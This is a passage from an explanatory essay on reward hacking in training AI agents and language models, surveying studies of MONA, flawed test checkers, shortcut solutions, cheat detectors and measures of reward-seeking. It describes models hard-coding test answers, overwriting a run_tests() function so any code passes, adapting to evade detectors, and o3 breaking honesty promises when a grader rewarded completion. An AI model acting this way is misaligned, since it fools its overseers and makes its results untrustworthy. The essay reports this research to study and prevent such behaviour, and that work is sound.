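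That loss is worth accepting only when the outcome measure can't be trusted. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. Agents have since come to cheat often enough to weaken this argument. However, MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, some models wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA had no effect on this behaviour, but a penalty for long code removed the incentive for it.

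The trainer therefore has to keep each step small enough to judge, without knowing in advance how small that is. Removing the reward for a multi-step hack also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't carry one out. The overseer might rate each step best when judging it separately, or the agent might have developed a goal of its own and planned towards it. Farquhar and colleagues credit Ngo's arguments for much of this second concern.

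### Replacing perfect approval with a learned judge

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* includes MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents. It also warns that rewarding only the final state of a long task leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released results and then replaced the perfect approval with a learned judge. Heath trained two simple models, one to estimate the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to the hack. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second.

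The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Most settings also had only one training run. With more training, such an agent might learn the task or learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

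## Right results reached for the wrong reasons

Approval feedback limits what an agent can gain by misleading its trainer, but it also gives up some performance. A trainer may still have reason to accept that loss even when they can measure results perfectly and so reward only real successes. A perfect measure of results doesn't show how the agent produced them, and the method matters once the agent faces a situation that its training didn't include.

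Suppose each of the lamp robot's training runs lasts one step, and the lamp is always on the robot's left. One controller veers towards the side with the higher reading, and another veers left whatever the readings are. Both get 2 cm closer to the lamp in every run, so measuring distance can't distinguish them. They behave differently only when the lamp is on the right. A trainer can reveal the difference by varying the lamp's position, but it is much harder to vary a language model's tasks enough to expose every bad method.

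### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

In 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tested whether a model could learn to cheat from training examples that contained no cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, short programming problems with the tests its code had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong. For example, the expected answer for the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 might be 20. Code can pass such a test only by treating its input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

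The researchers first told the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing, or it wouldn't be rewarded. Under this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks. The researchers sampled up to ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and used a second language model to filter out remaining hacks. They also checked many answers by hand and removed two or three hacks that the filter had missed. This left 146 examples, each with some written reasoning followed by honest code.

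Finally, the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these examples, but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking. The filter worked like a perfect outcome reward, because training reinforced only answers that ended in honest code. Even so, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, the model hacked less than it had before training.

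The likely cause is the reasoning in the training set. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the reasoning discussed adding a condition to pass the incorrect test, but the final code was correct. Training on the whole text made such reasoning more common in a model that otherwise rarely produced it, and a model that generates reasoning about cheating more often will sometimes cheat. Few passages were this explicit, though. In a random sample of ten, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline.

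Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model's outputs carry hidden statistical patterns that can pass its traits on to a copy of the same model. To test this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same examples, since an effect that depended on such patterns should disappear in those models. GPT-4o hacked more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the instruction left in, so hidden patterns can't be the whole explanation. They may still contribute, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

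Some readers found the result unsurprising because engineers already use a similar procedure to build a prompt's effect permanently into a model. Others asked for a version trained on the code alone, to show whether the reasoning caused the effect. One reader disputed the claim that training on honest answers without the instruction produced almost as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. The ordinary training kept the instruction to pass the tests, so the model could learn to hack only when that instruction was present.

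Turner saw the result as support for his view that a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. A reader objected that training on written reasoning will obviously make that reasoning more likely. Training on an answer alone strengthens whichever internal computation most easily produces the answer, which may not be the one the model used. The experiment supports only the claim about written reasoning.

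The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat. Ordinary training doesn't change the instruction between producing an answer and learning from it, and the researchers tested only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. But their result shows that honest outcomes in every training example don't guarantee honest behaviour afterwards.

### Shortcuts that earn full marks

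Models also reach right answers by poor methods without being told to. One problem was to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied likely candidates until one product matched. Its answer was correct, but it had skipped the number theory the problem was meant to test.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often models use shortcuts to solve problems. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it replaced the essential step with searching, guessing, or checking a remembered answer, without establishing that the answer had to be right. Unusual methods that properly supported the answer didn't count. Shortcuts made up 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very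 hard expert questions. On the two harder levels, the share of shortcuts among answers marked correct was highest for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, at 44.1%, and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 8.2%.

A panel of language models made these judgements and agreed with human experts on about 75% of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts identified by the experts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But at these error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses in any set where fewer than about 30% of solutions were shortcuts. The low figure for textbook problems suggests that the panel makes fewer false alarms on easy material, but the lower percentages for strong models could still be too high.

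The researchers also told three strong models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up instead. Under the strictest version of this instruction, the share of shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, from 41.5% to 33.3%. Answers that were both correct and properly derived fell by only 3.4 points, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. On competition mathematics, one version of the instruction raised the share of properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. Apparently, the models could solve some of these problems properly but hadn't done so without the instruction.

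Whether a shortcut is a fault depends on the target behaviour. If someone only needs the six primes, the search is good enough and rewarding the answer is the right choice. That reward isn't enough for training a model to derive results, because a lucky guess scores the same as a proof. Ren and colleagues studied finished models, so they showed that an answer-only reward wouldn't discourage shortcuts, but not that training on answers causes them.

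### When accepted answers rise and correct ones fall

A program usually decides whether an answer is correct, and it accepts some wrong answers. Rad and colleagues showed that when these errors are random, training still makes wrong answers rarer if the checker is right more often than not. But a fixed checker can accept the same kind of wrong answer every time, and the model can learn to produce answers of that kind.

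Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this does harm. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automatically checked answers.) Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). The reward depends only on p, so it can rise while correctness falls. This happens whenever

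p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

Suppose the share of answers accepted rises from 50% to 60%, while the error rate among accepted answers rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has improved, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 40% to 36%.

Moya and colleagues also derive what makes q grow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's adjustable numbers would have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. The share of accepted errors grows if and only if

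(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term with q is never negative, and it makes training reinforce accepted errors more strongly the more common they are. The other term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. It can also be negative and limit the errors. In a simulated task where 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

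In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. A checker tested only the last two digits of each answer, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct in those two digits but wrong in the earlier ones. At the start, 30% of the model's answers were correct, 30% were copied hints and 40% were rejected by the checker. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

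The training record doesn't reveal this failure. It contains the problems, the answers and the checker's decisions, and it would look the same if the task had required only the last two digits. Moya and colleagues prove that no program working from the record alone can determine whether accepted answers are wrong, or be guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers. More training data from the same checker doesn't help, so the trainer needs independent information about correctness.

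One remedy is to *audit* some accepted answers, which means checking whether they are really correct. Training then makes the audited errors less likely, but limits the adjustment so that it doesn't slow the growth in acceptance. Because every accepted answer is either right or wrong, any share that the errors lose goes to correct answers. The model answered correctly 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% of the time when a quarter were. Sampling worked so well partly because there was one obvious way to cheat. If a model had a hundred different tricks, auditing a quarter of its answers could miss the rare ones, and the formal guarantee requires the audits to cover every error.

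### Paying for good habits only when the answer is right

If rewarding the result isn't enough, the trainer could also reward how the agent reaches it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried this with a language model that answers questions using a search tool. Two such agents can be equally accurate even though one searches and the other guesses from memory, but the one that guesses will fail on questions whose answers it hasn't memorised.

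Verma's reward therefore had five parts. The main one was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's words match those of the reference answer. The agent also earned points for *grounding*, meaning that the text it had retrieved supported its answer. It lost points for using many searches, for repeating similar searches and for sending badly formed commands. The program added these parts together:

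reward = F1 + (weighted grounding points − weighted penalties)

This worked at first. By step 500 of training, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference answer on about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. The agent had learned to look like a careful researcher, which was easier than answering correctly. Training broke down at around step 1,300. Verma suspected the limit on answer length and doubled it, but training broke down again.

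Changing the weights wouldn't have solved the problem, because the agent could still collect points for good habits with a wrong answer. Verma instead multiplied those points by a *gate* that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + g × (weighted grounding points − weighted penalties), with g = F1 × σ(F1)

Here σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate rises smoothly from 0 for a completely wrong answer to about 0.73 for a perfect one. The table shows the effect for an agent whose habits are worth 0.4 points.

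| Answer | F1 | Reward when the parts are added | Reward with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partly right | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Right | 1 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

After this change, the agent could no longer raise its score by getting worse at answering. But the gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a wrong answer after a dozen searches scores the same as one after a single search. And if a new agent gets nearly every answer wrong, the gate rarely opens and the agent learns almost nothing about good habits, so Verma recommends teaching it by example first or giving partial credit.

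Verma also tried rewarding F1 alone. That agent made more and more searches, and its training collapsed by about step 600, so rewarding correctness wasn't enough here either. In a separate comparison, an agent trained without the gate did worse than one trained with it but didn't collapse completely, so the gate seems helpful but not essential. It's less clear which habits need rewarding, because the run without grounding points ran out of memory and Verma hadn't finished the runs that removed the other parts.

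### Learning to find the faulty step

Grounding and search counts are crude measures of method. A trainer could instead score the model's written reasoning, but penalising a model for stating bad intentions can teach it not to state them. It is safer to have a separate model check whether each step is valid. Training such a checker normally requires people to mark every step in many solutions, which is slow.

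Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model can learn much of how to judge the steps of a solution from a reward for its final verdict alone. Their method, TIPS, gives the model a problem and a worked solution. The model reasons about the solution, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then states whether the whole solution is correct. It earns 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if it isn't, regardless of how it marked the steps.

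The training set contained only 3,200 solutions, each labelled as right or wrong overall. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100. Another version of the model, designed to reason at greater length, improved from 60.3 to 85.2. A model 18 times as large, trained with labels for individual steps, scored 78.3.

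The method works because checking the steps is usually the best way to judge a mathematical solution. Jia and colleagues had proved that a learner can recover step rewards from totals if it has suitable data, and here the model recovers something similar by reasoning. Fan and colleagues put a lower limit on how much information the reasoning must contain about which steps are valid:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

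Suppose a model has to judge whether a solution is correct, and the solution looks equally likely to be right or wrong before the model reasons. That is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, up to 0.47 bits of uncertainty can remain after it reasons. Knowing whether each step is valid would leave only 0.1 bits of doubt about the correct verdict. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the validity of the steps.

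Knowing which of an AI agent's steps are valid may leave much more doubt about the outcome, because an agent can fail without taking a clearly wrong step. It may never take a necessary action, gather too little evidence or explore without making progress. If the remaining doubt in the example were 0.6 bits instead of 0.1, the lower limit would fall below zero and guarantee nothing. The measured gains were indeed smaller for agents. On a test of finding an agent's first mistake, three models improved by averages of 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points, and none found the mistake more than half the time.

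Training raised the model's score on the mathematical steps by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its marks and verdict, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't. Even a model that reasons can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. As training continued, one weaker model's verdicts improved while its ability to find the faulty step got worse, probably because it had learned to recognise solutions that look wrong. Fan and colleagues suggest ending training when the verdicts stop improving and the model's answers start getting shorter.

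### Penalising cheats or discarding them

A trainer who has a way to detect cheating still has to decide what to do with the flagged answers. One team compared the options by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a deliberate flaw. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the code. If the model wrote its own function with that name, it replaced the real one and could be made to approve any code.

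Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. Within about 100 training steps it had discovered this trick in every run, and afterwards it cheated on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it wrote a correct solution but still replaced the tests.

The team then tried two responses to detected cheating. With a *penalty*, a flagged answer lost as many points as a correct answer earned. With *screening*, the program discarded the flagged answer, so the model learned nothing from it. The team combined these responses with several detectors. One was a perfect detector with access to the real test results, and they made less accurate versions of it by reversing some of its decisions. Another was a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, and a third was a language model that read the answers.

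| Response | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% of answers cheated |
| Penalty | Perfect | About 0% cheated |
| Screening | Perfect | 0.9% cheated |
| Penalty | 90% accurate, with random errors | 15% cheated on average, because one run learned the trick |
| Penalty | Probe, about 80% accurate during training | 0% cheated |
| Screening | Probe | One run learned the trick |
| Penalty | Language model, about 50% accurate | Little cheating, but worse code |
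| Screening | Language model | Two of three runs learned the trick |

Screening with a perfect detector closely resembles Azarbal and colleagues' filter, and it left a similar gap. A correct solution that also replaced the tests passed the detector and earned full reward, so attempts to replace the tests became more common even though no successful cheat contributed to training. The penalty avoided this because it lowered the reward whenever replacing the tests produced a false success.

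An imperfect detector needs a larger penalty. In this experiment, a correct answer earned 3 points, and any properly formatted answer earned 0.5. A cheat that escaped detection therefore earned 3.5, while the penalty of 3 points left a detected cheat with 0.5. If the detector caught 90% of cheats, cheating earned an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5, so cheating still scored higher on hard problems. The penalty would have had to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.33 points, to remove this advantage. But when the detector was unreliable, penalties harmed the model's programming ability more than screening did, because honest answers lost points too.

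The probe prevented cheating better than the detector with random errors, even though that detector was more accurate. The probe may have picked up early signs of cheating, but the team had only three runs of each kind, and results varied a lot between them. In some runs, the model seemed to adapt to its detector. In runs where cheating became established, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one case the answers grew much longer, and the language model was worse at judging long answers.

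The team also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is wanted, then removing this instruction when people use the model. This reverses the change that Azarbal and colleagues made. The method is intended to make the model connect cheating with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. It gave partial protection, but in some runs the model still learned the trick almost completely.

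### Behaviour that depends on the grader

All these remedies are meant to detect bad behaviour, but a model can also behave well only because it expects to be rewarded for it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses *reward-seeking* to mean reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on that reasoning. A model can do this without reward hacking, or the reverse.

| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
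|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The model hard-codes the test answers because it expects this to score well | The model refrains from hard-coding because it expects a grader to notice |
| No reward-seeking | The racing boat circles for points without any concept of a reward | The model solves the task as intended without considering the reward |

The two cases without hacking produce the same results, so no outcome reward can distinguish between them. Adding more varied tasks doesn't help either if the model correctly predicts what each task's grader will reward.

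Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

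(how often the model uses f when the grader prefers it) − (how often it uses f when users prefer it)

A large positive difference means that the model follows its grader over its users. The documents have to cover both parties, because if they described only the grader, a model that wanted to please users might assume that users shared the grader's taste. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model could recognise that as a test. When they tried the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or company leaders, it identified the right party each time.

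They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Some documents stated that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and others stated the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
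|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise in 91% of cases when it had learned that honesty would be rewarded. A trainer who saw only those cases would probably conclude that the model was honest. The tendency to follow the grader also rose during training across 14 programming tests, though by different amounts. Preferences between other parties changed little. After the researchers trained a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward-hack, it followed its grader much more, with the average difference rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

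The documents may also have had other effects. Both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early version of o3 to well below its original rate, probably because they discussed honesty so much. Comparing the two sets is therefore more informative than looking at either figure alone. The results also do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on checked answers. It was trained differently from o3, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that training on outcomes need not produce reward-seeking.

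### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four AI organisations try to explain why some traits become more common during training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait spread. It predicts that training on a wider variety of tasks with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward.

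Suppose training consists of 10,000 runs. If they all use one kind of task, a habit suited to that task gets as much practice as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If the runs are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit suited to one kind gets practice in only 100 runs, while the general strategy can still earn rewards in all 10,000.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a simplified mathematical model, proposed a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The rarer it is initially, the more varied the training must be.

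Real training may not follow the simplified model, but the model's prediction complicates the usual advice to vary training conditions. Moving the lamp around the room stops the robot from learning to veer left every time, because only a controller that uses its sensors can then succeed. For a language model that can reason about its grader, the same variety removes narrow shortcuts but may strengthen the habit of working out what the grader will reward.
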